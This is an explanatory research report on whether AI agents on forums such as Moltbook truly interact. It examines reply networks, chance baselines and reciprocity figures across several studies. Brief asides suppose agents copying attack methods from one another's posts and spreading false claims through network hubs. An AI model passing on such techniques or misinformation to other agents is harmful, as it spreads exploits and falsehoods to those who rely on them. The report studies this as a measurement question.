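# Measuring whether a population of AI agents interacts or only produces output side by side

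## What makes a set of agents social

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, instructions and sometimes a memory, so that it can act without a person prompting each step. Since January 2026, very large numbers of these agents have been posting on public forums, and researchers have tried to find out whether they interact or merely write in the same place. The answer matters for safety as well as sociology, because only agents that respond to one another can pass on a trick, settle on a shared rule or divide up a task. Agents that don't interact may still all make the same mistake at once if they run on the same model.

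Fluent text is weak evidence of whether agents are interacting, since a language model can produce a plausible reply to almost any post. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, asked whether agents are social in the ordinary sense, meaning that they keep up an exchange in which each responds to the other. Holtz named two weaker patterns that can look like such an exchange. Many agents may react to one prominent post while ignoring each other's reactions, or agents may post a lot and get few or no replies. This report uses "parallel output" for text or actions that agents produce in the same place without affecting one another. Some researchers call this "parallel monologue".

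### Moltbook and how its agents work

Much of the field evidence comes from Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents that Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. As on Reddit, agents open topical communities, called submolts, where they write posts, comment in threads and vote. People may read the site, but only agents are allowed to post. At first Moltbook had no way of checking that a poster was an agent; in February it added a test meant to keep humans out. Holtz counted 44 posts on 28 January and about 7,400 two days later. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected over the 40 days to 9 March. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyses over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Moltbook has millions of registered accounts,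 but many never post. Meta bought the site in March 2026 and was still running it in December 2026 as one of the services of its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Moltbook meets the standard definition of a social network, which Boyd and Ellison published in 2007 and Zerhoudi and colleagues apply to it: users have profiles, keep lists of connections, and can browse those lists. But the definition doesn't require users to respond to each other. Aggregate statistics don't show whether they do, either. De Marzo and colleagues found that activity on Moltbook has a heavy tail, with a few agents accounting for much of it, that popularity follows power laws, and that attention to posts fades with time, all much as in human communities. Holtz cautions that heavy tails and short paths between members also occur in many networks that aren't social.

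The way agents run helps explain why a forum might fill up without any exchange. A typical Moltbook agent runs on its owner's computer under OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe three components. The gateway keeps the agent running, connects it to messaging services and executes its tools. Skills are text files that each describe one capability. The heartbeat is a timer that wakes the agent, every 30 minutes by default, to work through a checklist.

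Agents join Moltbook through a skill. A single request to the site's server registers the agent, and the owner then confirms the account by email and with a post on X. The skill file includes an entry for the agent's own checklist, with an instruction to fetch and follow Moltbook's current instructions if 30 minutes have passed since the last visit. On each visit, the agent downloads the same file as the other agents, looks at the feed, and may comment or write a post. Nobody pays the agent to take part, but the file includes encouragement, such as the line that "communities need participation to thrive". An edit to the file can change behaviour across the whole site.

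The least settled question is what agents remember between sessions. During a session, a model's output can depend on anything in its context window, the text it is processing at that moment, which will include other agents' posts. A post can affect the agent the next day only if the agent stores some trace of it and reads that trace again, or comes across the post again on the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that Moltbook agents have no persistent memory across sessions, but *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists agent-level memory among the features that distinguish Moltbook from earlier agent societies. Owners configure their agents separately, so each description may fit some of them. The disagreement matters because an agent that stores nothing has few ways to learn from other agents.

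### Umbrellas, dancers and children

Max Weber drew the basic distinction early in the twentieth century. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, he counted an action as social only if the actor takes account of other people's behaviour and is guided by it. People in a street who all put up their umbrellas when a shower starts are not acting socially, even though they do the same thing at the same time, because each is responding to the rain. Physical contact is not enough either. Weber compared the mere collision of two cyclists to a natural event, but he counted their attempt to avoid each other, or the insults and blows that might follow, as social. He also noticed that a source such as the press can act on thousands of scattered people in the same way, much as a single instruction file acts on all the agents that download it.

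One of Weber's exclusions from social action doesn't suit the study of AI agents. When someone learns a useful procedure by watching another person use it, Weber held that the other person's action caused the learner's, but that the learning is not social action because the learner is oriented to the procedure and not to the person. He was interested in subjective meaning, and he admitted that the line is often almost impossible to draw. Researchers who study agents have no access to subjective meaning and don't need it. If one agent copies a method of attack from another agent's post, the second agent's behaviour has changed the first's, and that influence is worth detecting.

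In a 1990 example from John Searle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, people scattered about a park run to a central shelter when a storm breaks. In a second version, people make the same movements as dancers performing a piece for that park. The individual movements are identical, but only the dancers act together. Searle attributed the difference to the participants' intentions. Each dancer has an intention of the form "we are doing this", while each person escaping the rain has only the intention "I am running to the shelter".

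Searle's we-intentions are of limited help here because, on his account, a person can have one with nobody else there, for instance while hallucinating a partner who is helping to push a car. So an agent's writing "we" in every post is no evidence that it has a partner. Other philosophers doubt that joint action needs a shared intention. One possible counterexample is serious environmental damage that many people cause together without anyone intending it.

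A more usable idea in the same literature is the philosopher Michael Bratman's requirement that people who act together intend their plans to fit. Plans that happen to fit are not enough if the participants would do nothing to restore the fit once it broke down. This suggests a test in which an outside observer trips one dancer and watches the others. If they adjust, their movements depended on the dancer who fell. If they carry on exactly as before, each was following the choreographer's script, which alone explains why they were in step. If a picnicker stumbled, the rest would keep running for shelter much as before, apart from swerving to avoid a collision.

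Searle also imagined a business school's graduating class in which everyone has absorbed Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand. Each graduate sets out to pursue selfish interests, believing that this is how to help humanity. They share an education and an aim, and may even know this about each other, but they do not cooperate. A population of agents that share an underlying model and an instruction file about helping the community thrive is in much the same position.

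The case most like a forum, because it involves talk, is the "collective monologue" that Jean Piaget described in the 1920s. Young children speak in each other's company about what they are doing without expecting the others to listen or understand. In the extracts in New Learning Online's *Piaget on the Language and Thought of the Child*, he says that children talk far more than adults and so seem more social, but only in appearance. The child talks to its neighbours almost without pause and rarely takes their point of view. The amount of talk therefore doesn't show how much exchange there is. Vygotsky criticised Piaget's early account of children's speech in *Thinking and Speaking*, so it is safer to use "collective monologue" as a name for a pattern than as a finding about childhood.

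### Interaction and its rivals

From here on, interaction means that one agent's behaviour depends on what a particular other agent did, beyond what their shared circumstances explain. This definition concerns only behaviour, not whether agents understand or experience anything. It is also stricter than the one used in much of the literature. Li and colleagues, for example, describe "interaction without influence" on Moltbook, counting any posting, commenting and voting between agents as interaction.

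The definition can be put in symbols. Let Y be what one agent does, X what a particular other agent did earlier, and C everything the two have in common, such as model, instructions, feed and the day's news. There is interaction if

P(Y | X, C) ≠ P(Y | C)

In words, knowing what the other agent did (X) improves the prediction of Y even for someone who already knows all the shared circumstances (C). In field data, nobody observes all of C, and any unrecorded part can look like an effect of X. An experimenter can avoid this problem by setting X at random and seeing whether Y changes.

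When agents behave alike, or one acts just after another, researchers need to rule out two other explanations before concluding that the agents interacted. One is a common cause, such as a shared model, instruction, feed or event, which makes agents behave alike without contact, just as rain makes strangers open their umbrellas at the same time. Li and colleagues lean towards this explanation for what Moltbook agents write about over time, citing the underlying model or the initial prompt as the cause.

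The other is scheduled response. An agent wakes because its timer has run out, reaches the item on its checklist about commenting, and comments on whatever is near the top of the feed. Holtz found that, among posts that drew a comment, the median wait for the first one was 24 seconds. Timers alone could produce a wait about that short. If 6,000 agents each wake every 30 minutes, spread evenly over the half hour, about 3.3 wake per second. If one waking in a hundred leads to a comment on a given new post (a rate invented for illustration), the first comment will arrive after about 30 seconds on average. A fast reply is therefore weak evidence that any agent was waiting for the post.

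Even a scheduled comment may involve some interaction, since its wording can depend on the post. To test this, we can ask how the comment would have differed if the post had been different. Holtz found one message repeated word for word 2,623 times. When such a message appears as a comment under a post, its wording does not depend on that post.

If neither a common cause nor a schedule explains the behaviour, the remaining explanation is that one agent affected another. The effect may be gone by the next session, as when a reply picks up a detail from the message above it. The stronger term "influence" means a lasting change in an agent's behaviour caused by contact with another agent.

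### The chance baseline

A measure of interaction means little unless we know what value it would take if the agents did not interact. This value is called the chance baseline, though "chance" is slightly misleading because the baseline has to include everything that the agents' shared circumstances produce.

Two agents that run on the same model can agree more than half the time without ever having been in contact. If the model picks blue 80% of the time when asked to choose blue or green, both agents pick blue with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both pick green with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. An observer who expected 50% agreement, as with two fair coins, would attribute the extra 18 percentage points to contact, when they come entirely from the model. If agents that had read each other's choices agreed 90% of the time, only the 22 points above 68% would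 remain to be explained.

This baseline came from a formula. A researcher can also get one by shuffling the data so that each agent's answer is paired with that of an agent it never met. A third option is a control run, in which the same agents do the same task without seeing each other. A control run is usually the most convincing, but it is rarely possible on a live forum, so field studies have to rely on formulas and shuffles.

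Shuffling can make a shared influence look like interaction. Suppose the agents still never meet, but their choices now depend on the feed. On half of all days it shows pictures of the sea, and each agent picks blue with probability 0.9. On the other days it shows forests, and the probability is 0.1. Two answers from the same day then agree with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Shuffling answers across all days breaks the link between answer and feed, which gives a baseline of 50% and 32 points of apparent interaction. Shuffling only within each day keeps the feed constant and gives a baseline of 82%, so the apparent effect disappears. A baseline therefore rules out only the common causes that the shuffle, formula or control run leaves in place.

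Li and colleagues include this kind of comparison in their definition of "AI socialization". They require that an agent's behaviour adapt because of sustained interaction in an AI-only society, beyond the drift it would show anyway and any change caused from outside.

### Six questions, in rising order of demand

A population of agents can show one kind of dependence between its members and lack another. A series of increasingly demanding questions is therefore more informative than a single yes-or-no question about whether the agents are social.

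1. Does anyone answer? On Moltbook this is nearly always so: Holtz found at least one comment under 94.6% of posts. Timers and checklists could produce that figure by themselves.
2. Does the exchange continue? The author of a post would have to come back to those who answered, or two agents would have to meet repeatedly.
3. Does the answer use the message? A reply that supports, contradicts or extends a specific point depends on that point. General praise would fit under any post.
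4. Does contact change later behaviour? Here memory becomes important, and so does the drift that an agent would have shown in any case.
5. Do shared rules form? The "other" in this case may be nobody in particular. Weber's example was money, which people accept because they expect an unknown multitude to accept it later.
6. Does the group act as a unit? Its members would have to adjust to one another, as dancers do when one of them falls, and the group's behaviour would have to contain something that no member's behaviour contains alone.

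The order ranks the criteria by how demanding they are, but a population need not meet them in sequence. An agent may read a post and adopt the technique it describes without ever replying. Like Weber's learner, this agent has changed its behavior through contact, but a study that counts only replies or exchanges will miss the change.

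## Building a reply network from posts, and what its shape shows

To find out whether agents answer one another, researchers usually turn a forum into a reply network, a graph with agents as points and an arrow from each agent to every agent it has answered. On Moltbook, several standard measures of this graph are similar to those in human communities. How strongly that resemblance suggests interaction depends on how the researchers built the network and on what else could produce the same shape.

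### From posts to arrows

The raw data are posts and comments, each with an author and a time. Each comment also has a record of the item it replies to. Suppose agent B comments on a post by agent A, and C then replies to B's comment. Holtz draws an arrow from B to A and another from C to B, treating a comment on a post and a reply to a comment alike. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, do the same with a snapshot taken about five days after Moltbook's launch. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, leave out replies like C's and count only comments on posts, because the part of Moltbook's interface they used did not return replies to comments.

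Counting only top-level comments can hide the exchanges researchers are looking for. When A answers B's comment under A's own post, the answer produces no arrow because it is a reply to a comment. The tie appears in both directions only if A also comments directly on one of B's posts. This probably helps explain why published figures for reciprocity, the share of arrows matched by an arrow in the other direction, range from about 1% to about 20% on Moltbook. Even when replies to comments are also counted, an arrow from B to A shows only that B commented, and A may never have read the comment.

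If B comments on A's posts fifty times, the researcher can draw one unweighted arrow or give the arrow a weight of fifty. An unweighted arrow treats one comment the same as fifty, but weighting lets a repetitive script dominate the network. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents in the Wild* that 8.0% of replies went to the agent's own content. These self-replies are easier to handle, and Price and colleagues drop them. Accounts with a common owner are a harder problem because replies between them look just like replies between strangers. Zhang and colleagues flagged 3,734 agents, 13.7% of the total, for similar names, simultaneous activity or duplicate content.

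Duplicates can come from the data collection or from the site itself. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 14,225 comments that their crawler had stored two to four times because its passes overlapped. They removed the extra copies, which made up about 0.2% of the records. Repetition on the site is far more common, and exact duplicates made up 34.1% of the messages Holtz collected. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia exclude posts flooded by spam, which they identify by repeated text and by a few authors writing many of the comments. These posts were 0.8% of the total but held about 10 million comments, roughly half of all stored comments.

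The time window affects even the simplest results. Holtz found that 94.6% of posts drew a comment in Moltbook's first three and a half days. Over 40 days, Zerhoudi and colleagues found comments under only 40.4% of posts, and the eight-month data of De Marzo, Marin and Garcia give about 44%. Near-universal commenting was therefore limited to the launch period. Short windows also split exchanges. If B answers A on Monday and A answers B on Tuesday, each day's network contains one unreturned arrow.

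Price and colleagues also built a network that links any two agents who posted in the same community, whether or not they replied to each other. It has about 32 million links among 10,191 agents, or about 62% of all possible pairs, mostly because so many agents had posted in the general forum. Almost all the links in such a network could join agents who never interacted. Mentions of other accounts by name are also unreliable evidence of interaction, because the named account may not exist. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network*, studied Chirper.ai, a site resembling X on which language-model agents write all the posts. They checked 232,858 mentions of accounts missing from their data and found that 99.83% pointed to accounts that did not exist.

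### The main datasets

| Source | Period | Agents | Posts | Comments | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January 2026 | 6,159 | 13,875 | 115,031 | At most 1,000 comments per post |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | To 4 February 2026 | 22,021 in the reply network | 122,438 | 496,921, plus 19,580 replies | Network covers English-language posts with a named author |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January–5 February 2026 | 27,269 | 137,485 | 345,580 | Fewer comments than Li, Ma and colleagues' snapshot from a day earlier |
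| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February 2026 | 15,083 | 20,040 | 192,410 | At most 100 comments per post; no replies to comments |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March 2026 | Over 120,000 | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million | Many nested comments missing; full threads collected again for 7,243 busy posts |
| De Marzo, Marin and Garcia | 27 January–6 October 2026 | 184,909 | 4,189,979 | 19,617,496 | About 85% of new posts captured live from June; long threads may be incomplete |
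| Zhu and colleagues (Chirper.ai) | Before April 2025 | 65,856 | 1,486,356 | 6,296,779 | Crawl started from agents that the site recommended |

These gaps aren't random, because a cap on comments per post removes arrows where attention is greatest. In the data of De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, posts with at least 100 comments are 0.49% of all posts but hold about 62% of all comments. Their analysis of discussion structure leaves these posts out, so its results describe typical threads and not the largest ones. Crawls of about the same period can also differ greatly in size. Price and colleagues have 20,040 posts up to 8 February, while Zhang and colleagues have almost seven times as many from a period three days shorter. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists further collections, including a time-stamped graph for studying coordinated agents.

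### Small worlds without conversation

Activity is heavy-tailed when a few agents do far more than the rest, with no typical level around which most of them gather. In Holtz's data, the share of agents with activity y falls roughly as y^−1.70, so agents with twice the activity are about a third as common. Three other measures describe how the ties are arranged:

- Path length is the smallest number of links that connects two agents, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Holtz's average is 2.91, within a connected group that contains over 97% of the agents in the network.
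- Local clustering is the share of pairs among an agent's neighbours that also have a link to each other. The average over agents is 0.470. Global clustering pools all such pairs across the network, so agents with many neighbours count for much more, and it is only 0.043.
- Assortativity is the correlation between the numbers of ties at the two ends of a link. Holtz's value of −0.210 means that agents with many ties tend to be connected to agents with few.

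A network with short paths and high local clustering is called a "small world". Li, Ma and colleagues found a similar shape in their larger network, with a path length of 2.39, clustering of 0.542 and assortativity of −0.185. They concluded that these features mirror those of mature human social networks. Holtz got similar numbers but did not draw that conclusion, because replies driven by attention alone could also produce them.

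A forum can be a small world by the usual criteria even if nobody in it has had a conversation. Suppose a forum has 101 agents, one of which is a script that leaves the same comment under a post by each of the others. The other 100 agents form 50 pairs, and in each pair one agent has commented once on a post by the other. The network has 150 arrows, none of them reciprocated. Its average path length is 1.97, because most pairs of agents are connected through the script. Its average local clustering is 0.99, because each ordinary agent has two neighbours, its partner and the script, and these are also linked to each other. Global clustering is only 0.03, and assortativity is −0.5.

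Some agents on Moltbook resemble the script. In Holtz's network, the median agent received replies from six others but replied to only one, although the average was 11.7 in both directions. A small number of very active repliers must account for the difference. Price and colleagues ranked agents separately for commenting on widely read authors and for attracting comments from active commenters, and no agent appeared in the top 20 of both rankings. A few prolific commenters would also produce the large gap between local and global clustering in Holtz's network.

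### Shuffling who answers whom

Researchers can use a degree-preserving shuffle to separate the effect of such agents from a real preference for particular partners. An agent's degree is the number of arrows it sends and receives. The shuffle picks two arrows at random, say A to B and C to D, and replaces them with A to D and C to B. It rejects any swap that would make an agent reply to itself or would duplicate an existing arrow. After many swaps the partners are random, but every agent still sends and receives as many arrows as before. Repeating the whole procedure perhaps a thousand times gives a range of values for each measure, which is the chance baseline.

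The shuffle doesn't change heavy tails in the number of ties, so they can't count as evidence that agents choose particular partners. In the invented forum, the script already has an arrow to everyone, so the shuffle can only re-pair the other 100 agents, and every shuffled version has exactly the same path length, clustering and assortativity as the original.

That forum would have looked remarkable against a weaker baseline, a purely random graph of the same density. It has 150 links out of 5,050 possible pairs, a density of 0.03, so clustering in the random graph would also be about 0.03. The forum's actual clustering of 0.99 is 33 times higher. Li, Ma and colleagues make this kind of comparison when they report that clustering on Moltbook is 670 times that of an equivalent random graph. Their arrows connect about 196,000 of 242 million possible pairs, a density of 0.00081, and dividing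 the clustering of 0.542 by that density gives about 670. Their random graph therefore matches the number of agents and links but not the hubs, one of which had 16,879 ties.

Clustering above the range of a degree-preserving shuffle would be better evidence, because it would mean that an agent's partners are connected to each other more often than their activity explains. Holtz reports no such baseline, so we don't know how much of the 0.470 would exceed one. Any excess could still have a common cause, since agents that share a topic, wake in the same hour or have the same owner tend to comment under the same posts. In their co-posting network, Price and colleagues found a tight cluster of 14 accounts that all promoted one cryptocurrency. A stricter shuffle would swap arrows only within the same day and community.

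### Chirper.ai and Mastodon

Most comparisons between agent and human networks take the human figures from older papers. Zhu and colleagues instead collected data from Mastodon, a microblogging service run on many independent servers, and computed the same measures for it and the agent site. Their networks record who follows whom, not who replies to whom.

On Chirper.ai, 76.42% of agents belonged to the largest group in which a chain of follows leads from any member to any other. On Mastodon the figure was 26.23%. Average clustering was lower among the agents, at 0.095 against 0.149. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe Chirper.ai as broadly connected but with few close-knit groups. They also removed the 5% of accounts with the highest PageRank, a measure of centrality explained below. Clustering then fell from 0.149 to 0.001 on Mastodon, but only from 0.095 to 0.060 on Chirper.ai. The human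 network apparently depended much more on its central accounts.

The sampling may explain part of the contrast. The Chirper.ai crawl started from popular, recent and much-used agents and then moved along follows and comments, which favours connected agents. The Mastodon sample included everyone who posted publicly on one server during 2024, even people with few ties, and automated accounts wrote about a quarter of the posts. The Chirper.ai data may also cover only a small part of the site. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) uses over 140 million posts from about 70,000 agents there, about 18 times as many posts as Zhu and colleagues gathered. It also reports a heavy-tailed distribution of follow ties. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examines whether agents that follow each other are alike, which is a question about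 influence.

### Whether any agent stays central

A network drawn once cannot show whether the same agents keep their positions over time. Li, Li and Zhou tested this on Moltbook with PageRank. An agent's PageRank is the share of time a reader would spend there if they moved from agent to agent along the arrows, taking heavier arrows more often and occasionally jumping to a random agent. It is high for agents that receive many comments, especially from agents that also receive many.

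Li, Li and Zhou built a separate network for each day, weighting each arrow by the number of comments. The share of PageRank held by the top ten agents dropped sharply after the first few days and stayed low. They then sorted each day's agents by PageRank, found the largest gap between consecutive scores, and called every agent above it a "supernode". No day had more than nine supernodes, and their identities changed from day to day. The researchers concluded that Moltbook had no lasting centre of influence.

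The number of supernodes is weak evidence, because every list of unequal scores has a largest gap. Scores of 0.010, 0.008, 0.007 and 0.006 yield one supernode even though no agent stands out much. If the second score rises to 0.0095 the next day, there are two. The top ten's share falls partly because the same total is spread over more agents as the network grows. Changes in which agents rank highest are stronger evidence, but an agent can be central on Tuesday just because it wrote that day's most popular post.

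Over longer windows, an agent called eudaemon_0 does recur, with the highest PageRank in both the twelve days studied by Price and colleagues and the snapshot used by Li, Ma and colleagues. In the twelve-day data, it received comments from 423 agents and commented on posts by 401, which is unusual on a site where most prominent agents do one or the other. Both datasets come from the same early weeks, so they don't show that its position lasted. A better test would be to compare the top 20 agents from week to week and check whether the overlap exceeds what posting frequency alone would produce. Even a stable list would show only that these agents kept getting attention, not that they influenced what other agents did.

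### Common ground with people, or a product of the feed

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia make the strongest case for a real resemblance to human communities. Besides heavy tails, they found that the rate of new comments on a post falls roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, as earlier work found on Twitter. Samples from seven months, February to August, followed the same curve. The number of direct replies grows in proportion to the size of a discussion, as on Reddit. They attribute such regularities to agents following majorities and favoring content that is already popular. They also argue that the tools of complexity science can describe a population of agents even when the inner workings of each agent are unknown.

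They also found one clear difference between Moltbook and Reddit. If n is the number of comments in a discussion, average upvotes grow as n^0.79 on Moltbook and roughly as n on Reddit. A discussion with ten times as many comments therefore has about six times the upvotes on Moltbook and about ten times on Reddit. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for downvotes, the poster's standing, contentious topics and the possibility that votes stop arriving before comments do. Its cause is still unknown. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that the agents' checklist included commenting but not upvoting. That could explain why votes are scarce, but a uniform reluctance to vote would reduce votes by the same proportion in small and large discussions and leave the exponent at 1.

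The rival explanation is that the feed produces the regularities. Moltbook can rank posts by score, so more agents see a post that gets a few early votes, and it then collects more comments and votes. Agents that comment on whatever is near the top will create a heavy tail even if they ignore who wrote what. Zerhoudi and colleagues take this view of commenting. But position in the feed is evidently not the only factor, because they also found that posts of over 500 words drew a response 84.8% of the time, compared with 16.6% for posts of ten words or fewer.

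Simple copying can produce the same kind of distribution. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied thousands of short-lived agents that used a small public wiki in June 2026. A model with one free parameter, in which agents copy what they see around them, reproduced the heavy-tailed distribution of the number of agents that met on a page. Copying another agent's choice is a form of interaction, so this heavy tail may well have come from contact. The explanation is credible because the wiki's record preserves what each agent could see before it wrote. Public crawls of Moltbook lack that information, and without it a tail caused by copying looks like one caused by ranking.

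The two readings are less opposed than they seem, because Reddit also ranks posts and Moltbook copied its design. The regularities among humans may therefore depend on the feed as much as those among agents do. If so, the similarity is real, but it is in how the sites distribute attention and not necessarily in how their members treat each other. An experiment could separate the effect of ranking from that of the agents' behavior by showing some agents the posts in random order. If the heavy tail shrank, ranking would be responsible for at least part of it.

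Two groups can produce the same total even when their members behave very differently. In a game where ten players each hold 10 coins, a group of people puts 50 coins in the common pot if five give everything and five give nothing. A group of ten agents also puts in 50 if each gives 5. Excluding everyone who gives nothing would leave only the five people who give everything, but it would not change the group of agents.

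De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that, after adjusting for size, deeper discussions on Moltbook are narrower, and that the relationship has nearly the same form as on Reddit. Random branching can produce this relationship, with depth and width both growing as the square root of the number of comments. On Moltbook, however, depth hardly grows at all, while width grows almost in proportion to the number of comments. The product of depth and width still grows in proportion to the number of comments, which is enough to produce the same curve.

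The difference matters for the paper's warning that misinformation could persist on Moltbook and reach the whole population through its hubs. The paper cites a result from the theory of epidemics on heavy-tailed networks, which assumes that contact sometimes passes the infection on. For agents, this would mean that an agent that reads a false claim sometimes repeats it where others will read it. A reply network cannot show how often that happens.

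## Reciprocity and lasting ties

A reply network can have hubs and short paths even if no agent answers back, so researchers also check how many of its links are reciprocated, meaning that each agent has replied to the other. On Moltbook few are, and several papers conclude that the agents broadcast to each other instead of conversing. That conclusion depends on how the researchers counted links, how many comments are missing from their data, and which baseline they chose.

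### Counting by arrows and by pairs

Holtz's network has 70,145 arrows, which connect 63,246 different pairs of agents. Each connected pair has one arrow, or two if the second agent replied in return, so 70,145 − 63,246 = 6,899 pairs are mutual.

There are two ways to turn this into a percentage:

- By arrows, reciprocity is r = 2 × 6,899 / 70,145 = 19.7%. Each mutual pair counts twice because it contains two arrows.
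- By dyads (pairs with at least one tie), it is 6,899 / 63,246 = 10.9%.

Both figures are correct. The first, r, is the chance that a randomly chosen arrow has a partner in the other direction, and the second is the chance that a randomly chosen connected pair, or dyad, is mutual. The dyad figure equals r / (2 − r), so it is about half of r when reciprocity is low, and both figures reach 100% when every tie is mutual. Comparing one study's arrow figure with another's dyad figure can therefore suggest a twofold difference between networks that are equally reciprocal.

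Density also affects r. In a group of ten agents where each has replied to six of the other nine, about two thirds of the arrows will have a partner even if everyone chose at random. Garlaschelli and Loffredo (2004), in *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed networks*, correct for this with

ρ = (r − a) / (1 − a)

where a is the density, the number of arrows divided by the number of possible arrows. An agent's replies to itself don't count, since nobody else could return them. The result is the correlation between having an arrow in one direction and having one in the other. It is 1 if every arrow has a partner, 0 if partners are as common as chance predicts, and negative if they are rarer. Food webs have negative values because two species seldom eat each other.

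For Holtz's network, a = 70,145 / (5,981 × 5,980) = 0.00196, so ρ = (0.1967 − 0.0020) / 0.9980 = 0.195. The correction hardly changes the figure because the network is sparse. It matters much more in small groups, where most agents may have contacted most others.

### Four figures from one site

Four studies of Moltbook give reciprocity values that differ by up to a factor of six. The dyad and density columns below are calculated from the numbers of agents and ties each paper reports.

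| Source | Data up to | Arrows | Reciprocity by arrows | By dyads | Density | Reciprocity ÷ density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 31 January 2026 | 70,145 | 19.7% | 10.9% | 0.00196 | 100 |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | 4 February | 209,504 | 12.9% | 6.9% | 0.00043 | about 300 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 February | 148,273 | 4.1% | 2.1% | 0.00020 | about 200 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | 1,151,825 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0.00008 | about 400 |

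All four studies appear to measure reciprocity as the share of directed links that are returned, so different denominators probably don't explain why their results differ. Holtz states this measure explicitly. Li, Ma and colleagues give no formula, but they used NetworkX, a software library whose standard function calculates reciprocity this way. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that 18,855 of 1,151,825 directed pairs are reciprocal, which would be 1.6%, but they report 3.3%. The higher figure is correct only if 18,855 is the number of mutual pairs, each with two directed links.

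Zhang and colleagues list 3,083 mutual pairs and 142,899 one-way pairs, which gives a reciprocity of 4.1% when counted by arrows. But these pairs would contain 149,065 arrows, 792 more than the paper's total. This would happen if the mutual pairs included 792 agents that replied to themselves. Without them, reciprocity would be 3.1%.

A longer observation window alone can't explain the decline either. Once a pair is mutual, it stays mutual in the cumulative network, so the number of mutual pairs can't fall as the window lengthens. Yet Zhang and colleagues have 3,083 mutual pairs by 5 February, while Holtz already had 6,899 by 31 January and the data of Li, Ma and colleagues imply about 13,500 by 4 February. The differences must therefore come from how the data were collected and processed.

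Missing comments lower reciprocity because a pair counts as mutual only if the crawl captures both arrows. If it captures each arrow with probability q, it captures both with probability q², and measured reciprocity falls from r to qr. Zhang and colleagues have 71% as many arrows as Li, Ma and colleagues. Random losses of that size would reduce Li, Ma and colleagues' 12.9% to about 9%, more than twice the 4.1% that Zhang and colleagues report. Either the missing arrows include an unusually large share of return replies, or the two teams processed the data differently in a way their papers don't describe. Li, Ma and colleagues also kept only English-language posts with a named author, which may contribute to the gap, although such a filter could raise or lower reciprocity.

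Growth and dropout probably explain more of the gap between Holtz's figure and that of Zerhoudi and colleagues. The later network has 16 times as many arrows but only 2.7 times as many mutual pairs, so most of the new ties went one way. Many of the agents that received them may no longer have been running. Of the 53,809 agents with at least five actions, 92.7% had stopped acting more than two days before the crawl ended. Suppose 100 agents each receive a reply, 60 never run again, and 10 of the other 40 reply in return. The overall rate is 10%, but the rate among agents that could have answered is 25%. None of the four studies adjusts for dropout in this way. Part of the apparent decline must also come from the crawl, which missed many nested comments, including authors' replies under their own posts.

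So the sequence from 19.7% to 3.3% doesn't show that agents became less responsive over time. To test whether they did, a researcher would need to collect all the data the same way, take the agents that received a first reply in a given week, and count how many answered within, say, three days while still active.

### What people are supposed to score

Holtz compares a reciprocity rate of 19.7% among agents with rates of 30–70% in some human online networks, and Zerhoudi and colleagues compare 3.3% with 22–60%. The sources for these human ranges support them only weakly, though the ranges have become the usual evidence that agents are much less reciprocal than people.

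The 22% comes from a 2010 study of Twitter by Kwak and colleagues, and it concerns follows, not replies. A follow takes one click and stays in place, whereas a reply requires new text and responds to a particular message. People often reply to accounts they don't follow and follow accounts they never reply to. Zerhoudi and colleagues also don't state whether 22% is a share of arrows or of pairs. If it is a share of pairs, the equivalent share of arrows is 36%.

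Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Kumar and colleagues for the reciprocity range of 30–60%, once for Reddit and once for human online communities in general. They don't specify the kind of tie, the time window or the denominator. For the range of 30–70%, Holtz cites "Influence of reciprocal links in social networks" and credits it to Gong and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues list an article with the same title, journal and article number under Zhu and other authors. At least one of the reference lists is wrong. Holtz also doesn't say whether the rates describe replies, friendships or follows.

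E-mail is a better comparison because it also consists of messages. Garlaschelli and Loffredo calculated ρ for two university e-mail networks and found 0.194 for one built from sent messages and 0.231 for one built from address books. Holtz's network has a ρ of 0.195. By this measure, Moltbook's agents in their first days were about as reciprocal as people using e-mail at a university. The match may be a coincidence, since e-mail is private, the observation periods differ, and later Moltbook studies found much lower reciprocity. But it does show that reciprocity of about 20% is within the human range.

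The best comparison would use the same kind of tie on a similar site. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) comes closest by comparing comment networks from Moltbook and Reddit. It counts how often each possible pattern of comments among three users occurs. Most connected patterns were more common on Reddit, including chains and patterns in which two users had commented on each other. One pattern, in which a user comments on two others who don't comment back or on each other, was much more prominent on Moltbook.

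This supports the view that Moltbook is the less reciprocal of the two, and here the human evidence is about comments, not follows. The size of the contrast is harder to judge because a few prolific commenters can dominate a count of three-user patterns. A script that comments on 1,000 unconnected agents and gets no answer creates 499,500 instances of the one-to-two pattern, one for every pair of recipients. The result may therefore reflect a few scripts more than the typical agent.

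### Far above chance, but which chance?

Reciprocity can be well below human levels and still far above chance. Even the lowest Moltbook figures are far higher than random replying would produce. In Holtz's network, a link is 100 times as likely to be reciprocated as density alone predicts. In the network of Zerhoudi and colleagues, it is about 400 times as likely, although reciprocity there is only a sixth as high as in Holtz's.

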